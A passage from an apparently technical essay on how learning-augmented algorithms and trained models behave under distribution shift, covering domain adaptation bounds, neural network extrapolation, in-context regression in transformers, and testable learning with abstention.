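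Benomar and colleagues also tested their one-max search rule on Bitcoin prices from 2020 to 2024. As the prediction got worse, the older rule's performance quickly fell to its worst-case bound, while the new rule's declined gradually. However, three quarters of the time they replaced the final price of a ten-week period with the lowest price of the five years, and they reported the worst result out of 100 periods. The test confirms that the theory works on price movements that are realistic until the last step. It can't show how often a trader would face such a collapse, because the researchers added the collapses themselves.

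The objection therefore has some force for traders, but much less in line search, where a slightly short prediction does harm without any further bad luck. If small errors are equally likely in both directions, half of all predictions are slightly short, and in each of these cases the searcher turns back just before reaching the object. The average ratio is then about 6, halfway between 3 and 9. Random lengthening with ρ = 0.5 lowers the average to about 4 when the errors are very small.

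Deadlines create the same situation. Elenter and colleagues describe a system that repeats a calculation with twice as much time on each run, so that it always has some result ready when a user interrupts it. If the user is due after 31 minutes, runs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 minutes finish exactly on time. If the user arrives a second early, the last run is unfinished and only the 8-minute result is available. The ratio of elapsed time to the longest finished run jumps from about 2 to almost 4. Any schedule with the best possible bounds, 2 when the user arrives on time and 4 otherwise, has this problem.

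Shortening every run by 5 percent lets the last run finish even if the user is up to 5 percent early, and it raises the ratio for a punctual user only to about 2.1.

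## What can be promised for a trained model when its inputs change?

The forecasts in learning-augmented algorithms usually come from a trained model. Learning theory's guarantees about that model's accuracy assume that its training data and the data it receives in use are independent draws from one distribution. If a model gets 5 percent of 10,000 fresh test examples wrong, its error on further data from that distribution is very probably between 4.6 and 5.4 percent. This estimate doesn't apply to data from other distributions.

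A *distribution shift* is a difference between the training distribution and the distribution in use. The guarantees that can be made after a shift depend on what changed.

### Inputs, labels and rules

Suppose a program sorts photographs from wildlife cameras into those that show an animal and those that don't. Three things can change:

- The inputs change if the cameras start taking more photographs at night. Any given photograph still has the same correct label. This is *covariate shift*.
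- The label frequencies change if animals become rarer, although a photograph of an animal looks the same as before. This is *label shift*.
- The rule changes if biologists decide that birds no longer count. This is *concept shift*, which some authors call posterior drift.

Label shift is the easiest to handle because the program's miss rate and false alarm rate stay the same when the share of photographs showing animals changes. If the program misses 10 percent of the animals and raises a false alarm on 4 percent of the empty photographs, its total error is 4.6 percent when a tenth of the photographs show animals and 7 percent when half of them do.

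As an example of covariate shift, suppose the program gets 2 percent of daytime photographs wrong and 32 percent of night ones. Its error is 5 percent when 10 percent of the photographs are taken at night, and 17 percent when half are. The general method for estimating the new error is to weight each test example by the new share of its kind divided by the old share. Here the weights are 5 for night photographs and 5/9 for daytime ones.

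Mohri's lecture slides on domain adaptation state the two conditions for this kind of correction. The rule must stay the same, and every kind of input in the new data must also occur in the old. The second condition, called *overlap*, can hold and still be of little use. If only 1 percent of the 10,000 test photographs were taken at night, everything we know about night photographs comes from 100 examples.

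Unlabelled data cannot reveal a change in the rule, because a photograph of a bird looks the same before and after the biologists' decision. Someone has to label new examples to detect it. Real shifts often combine all three kinds. A new hospital may have different scanners and sicker patients than the old one, and its doctors may draw the line between healthy and ill in a different place.

### A bound that covers all three

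Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that doesn't require the rule to stay the same. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on the email of current users and then given to a new one. They call the training domain the *source* and the new one the *target*. Leaving out a correction for finite samples, the bound for any model in a class H is

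target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ.

The source error is the model's error on the kind of data it trained on.

The second term compares the source and target inputs. Any two models in H disagree with some frequency on source inputs and some frequency on target inputs. Half the divergence d is the largest gap between these two frequencies over all pairs of models in H, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

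The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single model in H can achieve. It is large if the rule has changed so much that no model in H can do well on both domains.

With a source error of 5 percent, half a divergence of 10 percent and a λ of 2 percent, the target error is at most 17 percent. To see why, suppose the best joint model is wrong on 1 percent of each domain. Our model and the joint model can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which is at most 6 percent of the time on source data. They disagree at most 10 percentage points more often on target data, or 16 percent of the time. Our model can be wrong on target data only where it disagrees with the joint model or the joint model is wrong, so its error there is at most 16 plus 1, or 17 percent.

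As a degradation curve, the bound is a straight line, since each additional point of half-divergence adds at most one point of error. The line starts at the source error plus λ, because the same inputs can have different labels in the two domains even if the inputs haven't changed.

Ben-David and colleagues also give a cruder bound based on total variation, the measure used earlier for contaminated data. If only the inputs change, the error can rise by at most the total variation distance. For the night photographs this distance is 0.4, so the bound on the error is 45 percent, while the actual error is 17 percent. Total variation also counts differences that don't affect any model in H, and nobody can estimate it accurately from samples of arbitrary distributions.

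### Why the bound is usually too loose

The divergence is easier to estimate because half of it equals 1 minus the sum of two error rates, which are the source and target error rates of the best classifier at telling source inputs from target inputs. This classifier comes from a slightly richer class than H, built from the disagreements between pairs of models in H. If half the divergence is 10 percent, the best classifier's two error rates average 45 percent, so the domains are almost indistinguishable.

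Most shifts that people worry about are much easier to spot. If the classifier is right 90 percent of the time, the half-divergence is 80 percent and the guarantee in the example becomes an error of at most 87 percent, which is worse than the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin on a two-class task.

A large divergence doesn't mean the model will do badly. Suppose the new hospital's scanner prints a small logo in the corner of every image. If H is rich enough, it contains two models that disagree exactly when the logo is there, so the half-divergence is 1. But the model in use may ignore the logo.

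The correction for finite samples makes matters worse. It is

4√[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m],

where m is the number of unlabelled examples from each domain, δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails, and v is the *VC dimension* of H, the size of the largest set of inputs that models in H can label in every possible way. A linear classifier with about 1,000 inputs has a VC dimension of about 1,000. With 100,000 examples from each domain and δ = 5 percent, the correction is almost 200 percentage points. Getting it down to one point would take about 7.5 billion examples from each domain.

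λ also depends on target labels, which are usually missing when the bound is needed. *ODD* (2025), which proposes a method for estimating accuracy after a shift, notes that target performance is usually hard to determine from such bounds because the divergence is difficult to estimate.

Bounds for narrower classes of models can do better. *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026) derives one for a family of recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. In tests with three types of shift, the bound was always above the measured rise in loss, and for one type it was fairly close. Another bound, based on a different distance between distributions, was looser and applied only to small shifts.

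Ben-David and colleagues' result is still a useful account of what can go wrong, but it almost never gives a useful numerical guarantee for a product.

### No overlap, no promise

Suppose the wildlife program trained only on daytime photographs and now receives only night ones. Consider two possible worlds where every daytime photograph has the same label in both, but every night photograph has a different label in each. The program receives the same training data and unlabelled night photographs in both worlds, so it gives the same answers. Each answer is right in one world and wrong in the other, so the program's two error rates add up to 100 percent, and in at least one world it is wrong at least half the time.

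The second world sounds absurd, and we rule it out because we believe that a deer at night is still a deer and that its outline still helps to identify it. These beliefs are assumptions about the rule that the data don't contain.

Domain-adversarial training, a popular approach, tries to remove the shift by training a network to compute features that are useful for the task but don't reveal which domain an input came from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, points out that making the inputs look alike can't create labels where the source has no information.

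Matching the feature distributions across domains can even do harm. Suppose half the photographs in each domain show animals. The network could give night photographs with animals the same features as daytime photographs without them, and night photographs without animals the same features as daytime photographs with them. The features would then have the same distribution in both domains, so the divergence would be zero. The source error could also be zero while every answer at night was wrong. The bound would still hold because λ, computed with the new features, would rise to 100 percent, but nobody could detect that rise without labels for the night photographs.

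Training on data from several domains can help a model perform well on new ones. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) bounds the error on new domains by a measure of how varied the possible domains are, as long as good performance across them is achievable. If all the domains are similar enough, training on one is sufficient.

Another option is to assume that the rule has a simple form, such as a straight line, which two exact points determine everywhere. But this assumption helps only if the model continues the line outside its data, so we need to know how trained networks extrapolate.

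### Straight lines and constants

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied plain networks of ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. They trained these networks on various functions, then fitted a line to the outputs along straight paths from the origin out of the training range. Every fit had an R² above 0.99, where 1 means a perfect line.

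Any ReLU network is linear far enough from the origin in a given direction, because it consists of finitely many linear pieces. Surprisingly, trained networks become linear almost immediately outside the range of their training data. Xu and colleagues proved a version of this for infinitely wide two-layer networks trained in very small steps. In these networks, the slope at distance t from the origin differs from its final value by an amount of order 1/t.

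If such a network learns x² between −1 and 1 and continues with the slope it has at the edge, it will compute about 2x − 1 for larger x. This gives 5 instead of 9 at x = 3, and 19 instead of 100 at x = 10. In the experiments, the networks also failed to extrapolate cosines and square roots.

ReLU networks extrapolated linear functions when the training data covered every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when one input was constant throughout training or when some inputs had only one sign. This requirement is stricter than that of ordinary linear regression, where two points with different positive x values are enough to determine a line. A ReLU network trained only on positive values may bend at zero. Xu and colleagues suggest that the same problem arises when training photographs show camels only in deserts, because some combinations of features are missing.

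*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) confirms the straight-line extrapolation but shows that it depends on the network's design. Many modern networks, including most transformers, contain *layer normalisation*, which rescales the numbers in a layer to a standard mean and spread. In the paper's experiments, networks with two layers of 128 ReLU units learned a sine, a line and a parabola. Beyond the training data, the outputs continued in a straight line and grew without limit if the network had no normalisation, but soon levelled off if it had a single normalisation anywhere.

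Ziomek and colleagues also prove that, for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, one such layer keeps the expected output bounded for every possible input. Without the layer, some training sets lead to arbitrarily large outputs. They describe the bound as a safety certificate, for example for a controller that sets the voltages in a robot arm. That description is reasonable if the danger comes from extreme outputs, but a bounded output can still be wrong, and for a linear function the network without the layer is more accurate. The proof depends on how training finds the weights, because other weights that fit the training data equally well can give unbounded outputs even with normalisation.

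Models behave differently on images and text. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that predictions tend to drift towards a constant as the inputs become less familiar. This constant is close to the best answer one could give without seeing the input. For a classifier, that answer is the class frequencies in the training data, so a network trained on ten equally common classes would move towards 10 percent for each.

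They tested this on eight datasets with shifts such as blurred photographs, sketches instead of photographs, and reviews by different writers. To measure the shift, they trained a small classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs, similar to the way Ben-David and colleagues' divergence is estimated. The further the new inputs were from the training inputs by this measure, the closer the average prediction was to the constant.

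Kang and colleagues also looked for the cause. Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants. Unfamiliar inputs match the weights less well, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the constants dominate the result.

A designer can use this by making the constant answer a cautious one. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict rewards, which were 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns an average reward of 0.1 − 3.6 = −3.5, so the best constant choice is to decline. A network that drifts towards the constant on strange inputs will then decline more often on them, even if nobody has labelled them as strange.

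This tendency isn't guaranteed to hold, though. It failed for adversarial inputs, which someone has altered on purpose to mislead the network, and Kang and colleagues say they can't yet characterise when it holds. It also concerns averages over whole datasets, which could easily hide a few confident mistakes.

The straight lines and the constants are compatible because the experiments changed the inputs in different ways. Xu and colleagues made the inputs increasingly large in a fixed direction, which makes the signal in a ReLU network grow too. A sketch of a dog differs from a photograph of one in direction rather than size. The theoretical analysis by Kang and colleagues also assumes inputs of limited size.

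### Does a better model stay better?

Knowing how predictions drift doesn't tell us how accurate they will be. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, approached this by comparing models instead of shifts. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and measured each one's accuracy on familiar data and on shifted data. For many shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a line:

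| Familiar data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | New collection of the same kind | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | New collection of the same kind | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

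The line appears when each accuracy is replaced with the matching point on a normal curve, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent. If a shift lowers every model by 0.5 on this scale, an accuracy of 90 percent falls to 78 percent and one of 99 percent falls to 97 percent. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data usually moved it along the line.

This is far more regular than the theory requires, since a bound on the gap between two accuracies allows the points to lie anywhere in a wide band. But the line is a weaker guarantee than it may seem. Finding it requires labelled data from the new distribution, and it describes many models under one fixed shift, so it doesn't show what a slightly larger shift would do to any of them.

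The pattern had exceptions from the start. Models that classified tissue samples from familiar hospitals with 95 percent accuracy ranged from about 50 percent, no better than chance, to 95 percent on samples from a hospital they hadn't seen. Averaging over ten training runs didn't remove the variation. Adding random noise to the small photographs also broke the pattern.

Later work suggests that the line can hide failures even where it holds. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for large subsets on which models with higher familiar accuracy do worse. Among 1,800 models that look for abnormalities in chest X-rays, the correlation between familiar and shifted accuracy was 0.86 on the full set but −0.60 on a subset with 77 percent of the images.

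A stronger model can be more accurate overall than a weaker one, yet less accurate on the group that most of the images come from. Suppose that with the stronger model, accuracy falls from 70 to 68 percent on 77 percent of the images but rises from 50 to 80 percent on the rest. Overall accuracy then rises from about 65 to 71 percent.

A search for negative correlations will tend to find some, so the team's checks matter. They selected the images with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the selected subsets aren't simply collections of hard images. The models that improved overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining. The affected share was much smaller in other test sets, for example 6 percent for drawings of objects.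 The preprint says that the line is "often" an artifact of mixing different kinds of examples, but Salaudeen and colleagues' conference abstract says only that it can be one, which fits the evidence better.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* goes further, arguing that many test sets leave out the shifts that would lower a model's accuracy if it relied on shortcuts, such as recognising camels by the sand. If so, the line partly reflects which shifts researchers chose to collect. Choosing between models by their accuracy on familiar data still seems sensible when nothing else is available, but not when choosing a model for a particular group of patients.

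### Regression from examples in a prompt

In linear regression, a trained model can be compared with an exact solution. During *in-context learning*, a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, answers a new question from a few worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. For regression, the prompt contains pairs of an input and its value, followed by one more input. If the examples are exact and there are enough of them, least squares gives the right answer for any inputs and any slope, so any error on shifted data comes from the network.

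The usual version of this test comes from Garg and co-authors (2022), who trained transformers from scratch on random linear functions. According to *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024), their networks performed well when all of a prompt's inputs came from a random ten-dimensional subspace of the input space. They performed worse when the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, so that the tenth direction had a hundredth of the variance of the first.

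The simplest transformers show why changed inputs cause errors. A single layer with linear attention can perform one step of gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps. With one input variable and a first guess of zero, the step estimates the slope by multiplying the average of xy by a fixed number, whereas least squares divides the average of xy by the average of x² in the prompt.

If x² averages 1 in training, the fixed number can be 1 and the two methods agree. If the inputs then triple, x² averages 9. Least squares still finds the right slope, but the single step gives a slope nine times too steep. If the slope changes but the inputs don't, the single step remains correct, because doubling every y doubles the estimate.

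In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023), Zhang, Frei and Bartlett found that such layers fail on changed inputs even after training on many different input distributions, which makes sense if one fixed number has to serve for every distribution. Larger transformers with nonlinear parts did better, especially after varied training.

The larger networks have limits too. In *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* (2023), a transformer performed fairly well on inputs between a third and twice their usual size, but not on much larger ones. The functions in that study came from a known mixture, so the ideal method uses the mixture as well as the examples. That method was less sensitive to input size than the transformer. When the slopes changed instead, both deteriorated in much the same way, so a good part of that loss probably comes from relying on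 the mixture.

More varied training widens the range of inputs a network can handle. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) gave each of eight inputs a new random variance between 0 and 2 in every training prompt, and this clearly improved performance on changed inputs.

Variety in the training functions also matters. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, considered slopes that all lie in a low-dimensional subspace, such as a plane within a larger space. A single linear attention layer trained on one subspace can't handle others, but if it trains on several, it can handle every angle between them, including angles absent from training. This resembles the requirement that training data for a ReLU network cover every direction. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank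 Tasks in-Context* (2025) derives an error term that grows as new tasks depart from the structure of the training tasks.

Positive results also exist for more complex functions. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) proves that in-context regression can adapt to how smooth a function is and still tolerate some shifts in the distribution of functions. In its experiments, the errors with and without the shift were close.

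Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, report much worse results for a change in scale. They trained 12-layer transformers on polynomials with coefficients between −1 and 1, then tested them with larger coefficients and the same inputs. The table shows the mean squared error for straight lines. Least squares is exact throughout. The last row shows a simple method that averages the examples' values, giving nearby examples more weight.

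| Largest coefficient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 10.36 | 27.06 |
| As a share of the error from always answering 0 | 0.002% | 2% | 16% | 39% | 48% | 61% |
| Weighted average of examples | 0.023 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 1.14 | 2.75 |

On familiar data, the transformer's error is more than 2,000 times smaller than the weighted average's, but it becomes the larger of the two once the coefficients reach 3. Naim and colleagues call this collapse a cliff, and they found it for polynomials of every degree up to six.

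Whether this rise in error counts as a cliff depends on the standard. Doubling the coefficients multiplies the error by more than 4,000, but the result is still only about 2 percent of the error from always answering zero. Error at this scale is tolerable for someone who needs only rough answers. It is much more damaging to the proposal, made by some researchers, that transformers carry out least squares or gradient descent internally. Least squares has no error at any of these scales, and even the single gradient step above would handle larger coefficients perfectly. These transformers apparently learned something that matches least squares only near the training range.

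Part of the reason is the normalisation that Ziomek and colleagues recommend. These transformers normalise the numbers just before computing the answer, so their output can't exceed a fixed limit. Such a limit protects a robot arm from extreme voltages, but the values on a sloping line grow without limit, so the network must fail once the correct values are large enough.

Naim and colleagues then trained a transformer without this last normalisation. It did very well on familiar data, but its error still grew sharply as the coefficients increased. They found a second problem in the attention mechanism, which can put most of its weight on a few examples when the data shift.

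The pattern also persisted after longer training, with a wider range of training functions, and when the values in each prompt were divided by their own scale and the answer multiplied back. The last result is puzzling, because dividing a line with coefficients up to 10 by 10 gives a line from the training range. Since rescaling didn't remove the pattern, the size of the numbers is probably not the whole problem. But these are small networks trained only on regression, and the experiments don't test whether a language model with much broader training would follow a rule further.

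## Can an algorithm tell that its assumptions have failed?

A transformer that has learned regression on problems with small coefficients also returns a number when the coefficients are large, and nothing in its output shows that the number is unreliable. It would do less harm if it detected the change and returned no answer, warned the user or passed the problem to least squares. But checking takes time and data, and it can raise false alarms.

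Checking an assumption can also take far more work than running the algorithm that relies on it. Confirming that a list of 1,048,575 entries is sorted means comparing every neighbouring pair, while binary search reads at most 20 entries. A *property tester* avoids most of this work by solving an easier problem. With high probability, it must accept any input that has the property and reject any input that is far from having it. For inputs in between, either answer is allowed.

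For lists without repeated entries, a well-known tester picks random positions, runs a binary search for the entry at each one, and rejects the list if any search fails. The entries that binary search can find are in the right order among themselves, because where the searches for two of them diverge, the smaller entry lies to the left. So if more than 1 percent of the entries would have to be removed to leave a sorted list, each search has more than a 1 percent chance of failing. The tester then has at least a 95 percent chance of finding a failure within 300 searches, which take about 6,000 reads in a list of a million entries.

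If only the middle entry is damaged, as in the earlier example, about half the searches fail, so ten searches all miss the problem only about once in a thousand tries. The tester will probably overlook a damaged entry that few searches read, but that entry does little harm. In effect, the tester checks whether binary search works on the list. Researchers have used the same approach when nobody can directly verify an assumption about the data.

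### Why no sample can confirm that data are Gaussian

A trillion points drawn from a Gaussian distribution can define a new distribution, which picks one of those points at random each time. Its total variation distance from the Gaussian is 1, the largest possible, because a Gaussian has zero probability of producing any of a trillion points fixed in advance. But a sample of 1,000 from the new distribution contains a repeated point only about once in two million tries, and without a repeat it looks just like 1,000 Gaussian draws. The same construction works for larger samples if it uses more points.

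Testing is less hopeless when the data are made up of n yes-or-no features, but checking whether all combinations of the features are equally likely still takes on the order of 2^(n/2) examples, which is about a quadrillion for 100 features.

Many fast learning algorithms assume that their data is one of these two kinds. One such algorithm learns a *halfspace*, a linear classifier that multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds the results, and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Some labels may be wrong, so the goal is an error rate within ε of the best halfspace's. With n Gaussian features, the algorithm takes roughly n^(1/ε²) steps. Without an assumption about the data, every known algorithm for this problem takes time exponential in n.

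Measuring an algorithm's error on fresh examples isn't enough to tell whether its assumptions hold, as Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022) explain in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*. Suppose an algorithm for learning halfspaces on Gaussian data has an error of 25 percent. The data may be Gaussian and the best halfspace may have an error of 24 percent, in which case the algorithm has worked as intended. Or a nearly perfect halfspace may exist, and the algorithm missed it because the data aren't Gaussian.

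### Testing only what the proof needs

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's solution, now known as *testable learning*, pairs the learner with a tester. The pair has to meet two requirements:

- If the data satisfy the assumption, the tester probably accepts them.
- Whatever the data are, it is unlikely that the tester accepts them and the learner then misses its guarantee.

The tester may therefore accept data that violate the assumption, as long as the learner still succeeds. For halfspaces and Gaussian data, the pair works as follows:

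1. Reject the data if too many examples have a feature with a very large value. Otherwise, discard the few examples that do.
2. Compute the average of every product of features, up to a certain number of factors. In a standard Gaussian, for example, x₁ averages 0, x₁² averages 1, x₁x₂ averages 0 and x₁⁴ averages 3. Reject the data if any average is off by more than a tiny tolerance.
3. Otherwise, fit a polynomial of limited degree to the labels, and classify new examples by comparing its value with a threshold.

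The averages in step 2 are the *moments* of the data. If they are close enough to Gaussian moments, only a little of the data can lie far out in any direction or crowd into any narrow strip. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that each halfspace then has a polynomial of limited degree that approximates it well on these data, which is all that step 3 needs. A distribution on a fixed set of points can pass the test if there are enough points, even though its distance from the Gaussian is 1. The test is right to accept it, because the learner's guarantee holds for it too.

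The method is far from practical. For an ε of 10 percent, the paper's formula requires products of up to about 281,000 factors. Follow-up work reduced the running time to roughly n^(1/ε²), where n is the number of features. This matches the running time of the learner without a tester, but with ten features and the same ε it is still about 10^100 steps. The result is important because it shows that testing need not make the running time grow much faster with the number of features.

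For some problems, testing the assumption makes learning much slower. A known algorithm learns convex sets from Gaussian data in roughly n^(√n) steps for a fixed ε, but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that any tester-learner pair for this task takes time exponential in n. Their proof again uses a distribution on a fixed set of points. In many dimensions, almost none of the points lies between the others, so for nearly any choice of points there is a convex set that contains those points and none of the rest. Random labels can therefore fit a convex set perfectly. A tester with too few examples can't distinguish these data from Gaussian data, and the learner can't predict the label of a point it hasn't seen.

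Assumptions about errors in the labels can be tested too. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, 2025) gives an efficient method for halfspaces and Gaussian data when each label is flipped with some probability below one half, which may differ from input to input. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) addresses halfspaces with any threshold. But if the assumption is that every label is a fair coin toss, testable learning takes more than polynomial time. Ordinary learning is trivial in that case because every classifier is wrong half the time, but testable learning is harder because the tester must rule out a hidden pattern in the labels.

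### When the new data come from elsewhere

Testable learning assumes that the training data and the data the classifier is later used on come from the same distribution. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) drops this assumption. Its learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled examples from the new source. It either rejects the new data or outputs a classifier with a guaranteed bound on its error on that data, and it must accept if the training and new inputs come from the same distribution.

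If one function in the class labels both the training data and the new data correctly, the error on the new data is guaranteed to be at most ε. Otherwise it is guaranteed to be at most a constant times λ, plus ε, where λ is the lowest combined error from Ben-David and colleagues' bound. No algorithm can remove λ from the guarantee, so a change in the labelling rule can still go unnoticed. The advance is that the learner never has to compute the divergence between the two sets of inputs, which takes exponential time with all known methods, even for halfspaces.

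For example, suppose the true boundary in two dimensions is a straight line through the origin, and the training data determine its angle to within one degree either way. The possible boundaries disagree only inside two wedges, which together cover 4 of the 360 degrees around the origin and so contain about 1 percent of standard Gaussian data. The learner counts how many new points fall in the wedges. If 1 percent do, the classifier is wrong on at most about 1 percent of the new data, but if half do, the learner rejects. New data very different from the training data can still pass if few of the points fall in the wedges.

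This doesn't work if the boundary is so far from the origin that every training example has the same label, because the data then contain almost no information about the boundary's direction. In that case, Klivans and colleagues check the moments of the new data. If the moments match, few new points lie far out in any direction, so few can be beyond the boundary, and giving every new point that label is safe.

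*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, 2025) extends the approach to neural networks that predict numbers. For networks with one hidden layer of smooth (sigmoid) units, the running time is polynomial if the training distribution meets certain conditions. These networks are much simpler than those in commercial products.

### Declining single inputs

Rejecting a whole batch because a few inputs are strange also throws out the normal ones. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) instead lets the learner decline individual inputs. A learner that declines everything makes no errors, so the paper limits both how often the learner answers a new input wrongly and how often it declines an input from the training distribution.

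Their algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier. It then looks for another classifier in the same class that agrees with the first on all the training examples but disagrees on many of the new ones, and it declines every input where the two differ. It repeats this until no such classifier is left. If the original classifier still made many errors on the remaining inputs, the true function would be such a classifier, so the search would not have stopped. Because the algorithm never declines a training example, it rarely declines fresh inputs from the same distribution.

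Let d be the VC dimension of the class, and suppose the learner has n labelled training examples and n unlabelled new ones. If some function in the class labels everything correctly, then with probability at least 1 − δ

error on new inputs ≤ 2e and rejection rate on familiar inputs ≤ e, where e = √(8d log(2n)/n) + 8 log(16/δ)/n.

For a linear classifier with nine features, d is 10. With δ = 5 percent and 100,000 examples of each kind, the error is at most about 20 percent and the rejection rate at most about 10 percent. With 10 million of each, the bounds are about 2.3 and 1.2 percent. These bounds hold for any new inputs, even ones chosen by an adversary who knows the classifier.

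The share of new inputs that the learner declines is at most e plus the total variation distance between the two distributions. For the shift to night photographs, that distance is 0.4, so the learner declines at most 40 percent plus e. A shift therefore causes missing answers instead of wrong ones, and their share grows at most in proportion to the shift.

The protection can add errors or rejections even when there is no shift. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that errors and rejections together must be of order √(d/n) for some classes, while ordinary learning without a shift achieves d/n, apart from logarithmic factors. If the best classifier in the class has an error rate of 2 percent, no algorithm can guarantee that the error and rejection rates both stay below 5 percent.

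*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) emphasises that the learner also needs the unlabelled new inputs. Without them, an adversary who finds one input that the learner gets wrong can send it over and over. In experiments with handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on lower-case letters and tested it on a mixture of lower-case and capitals. In another test, they gave it many copies of letters it had misclassified. A simple version of their method kept accuracy high, and most of the letters it declined to classify were capitals or repeated mistakes.

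Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that the inputs an algorithm declines to classify may come disproportionately from one group of people. Programs that infer gender from photographs, for example, have been much less accurate for people with dark skin. Declining to classify these people reduces the errors but still leaves them with worse service. In such cases, they recommend collecting more varied training data or not using machine learning at all.

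### Is the tester itself brittle?

A tester that accepts only when its assumption holds exactly may reject almost everything in practice. Suppose one standardised measurement in a million is entered as 1,000. This changes the distribution by only 0.000001 in total variation distance, but the average square rises from 1 to 2, so the data fail any strict test of moments. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, point out that earlier methods can reject new data even when the shift is far smaller than the error the user is willing to accept.

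A tester is sometimes right to reject a tiny violation. The tester for sorted lists, for example, should reject a list with a damaged middle entry, because binary search fails on half of it. But rejection is a fault if the learner could have coped with the violation, and Goel and colleagues show that learners often can. Their *tolerant* version must accept whenever the total variation distance between the old and new inputs is at most θ. Its guaranteed error is a constant times λ, plus 2θ + ε, so tolerating a shift of 2 percent adds 4 percentage points to the guaranteed error.

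The method requires only that no polynomial of limited degree has a much larger average square on the new data than on the training data, which is a weaker condition than matching moments. If a polynomial violates this condition, the algorithm removes the points where that polynomial is largest and checks again. This is similar to the filtering method for contaminated data. In the example above, the algorithm would remove the values of 1,000 and accept the rest.

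For halfspaces and shifted data, the tolerant method has the same stated running time as the earlier non-tolerant method. In testable learning without a shift, tolerance raises the running time from roughly d^(1/ε²) to d^(1/ε⁴), where d is now the number of features. Both tolerant methods are much faster than general tolerant tests of whether two distributions are close, which take time exponential in d.

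This is a good reply to the objection, but the results apply only when the training data have one of a few standard distributions, such as a Gaussian, which photographs and text do not. The tester may still reject the whole batch as soon as the shift exceeds θ. Declining individual inputs avoids this jump. Goel and colleagues give the first algorithms for doing so whose running time isn't exponential in a power of d, again for standard training distributions.

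### Testers that may abstain

In 2026, two papers by the same four researchers applied these ideas to property testing itself. A property tester might check whether an unknown labelling rule is a halfspace before anyone trains a linear classifier. Most fast testers assume that the inputs have a particular distribution, and their answers mean little if they don't. *Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) allows a tester to abstain when the assumption fails, but not when it holds. If the tester accepts or rejects, its answer must be reliable for any distribution.

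Many of these testers run a simpler test twice, once on the real inputs and once on inputs they generate from the assumed distribution. If the two runs give similar results, the tester reports the result, and otherwise it abstains. The tester doesn't accept a rule that is far from having the property on the real inputs, because the simpler test rejects that rule in the first run. It also doesn't reject a rule that has the property, because such a rule passes on the generated inputs.

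The table shows how the number of examples or queries grows with the number of inputs n, for a fixed accuracy. A conjunction is a rule that answers yes only if certain inputs have certain values. A monotone rule's answer never changes from yes to no when an input changes from 0 to 1.

| Property | Assumption taken for granted | Tester may abstain | No assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | constant | constant | about n^(1/3) |
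| Halfspace, tester chooses inputs | constant | at most about n^(2/3) | about n |
| Halfspace, random examples only | about √n | at least about n^(2/3) | about n |
| Monotone, inputs chosen in advance | about √n | exponential in n^(1/4) or more | exponential in n |

An algorithm that can abstain gives trustworthy answers for conjunctions with almost no extra resources. For monotone rules, it needs vastly more resources, even though it only has to detect that the distribution is wrong and can then decline to answer.

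Halfspace testers designed for the standard Gaussian can also fail on Gaussian data whose variance is 1 in some directions and very slightly larger in others, which surprised Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026). In *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing*, they proved that for sufficiently fine accuracy, any tester that works for all such data from random examples alone needs at least about n^(2/3) examples, where n is the number of features. Ignoring constant factors, a million features would require 10,000 examples, compared with 1,000 for the standard Gaussian.

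### Unfamiliar inputs and neural networks

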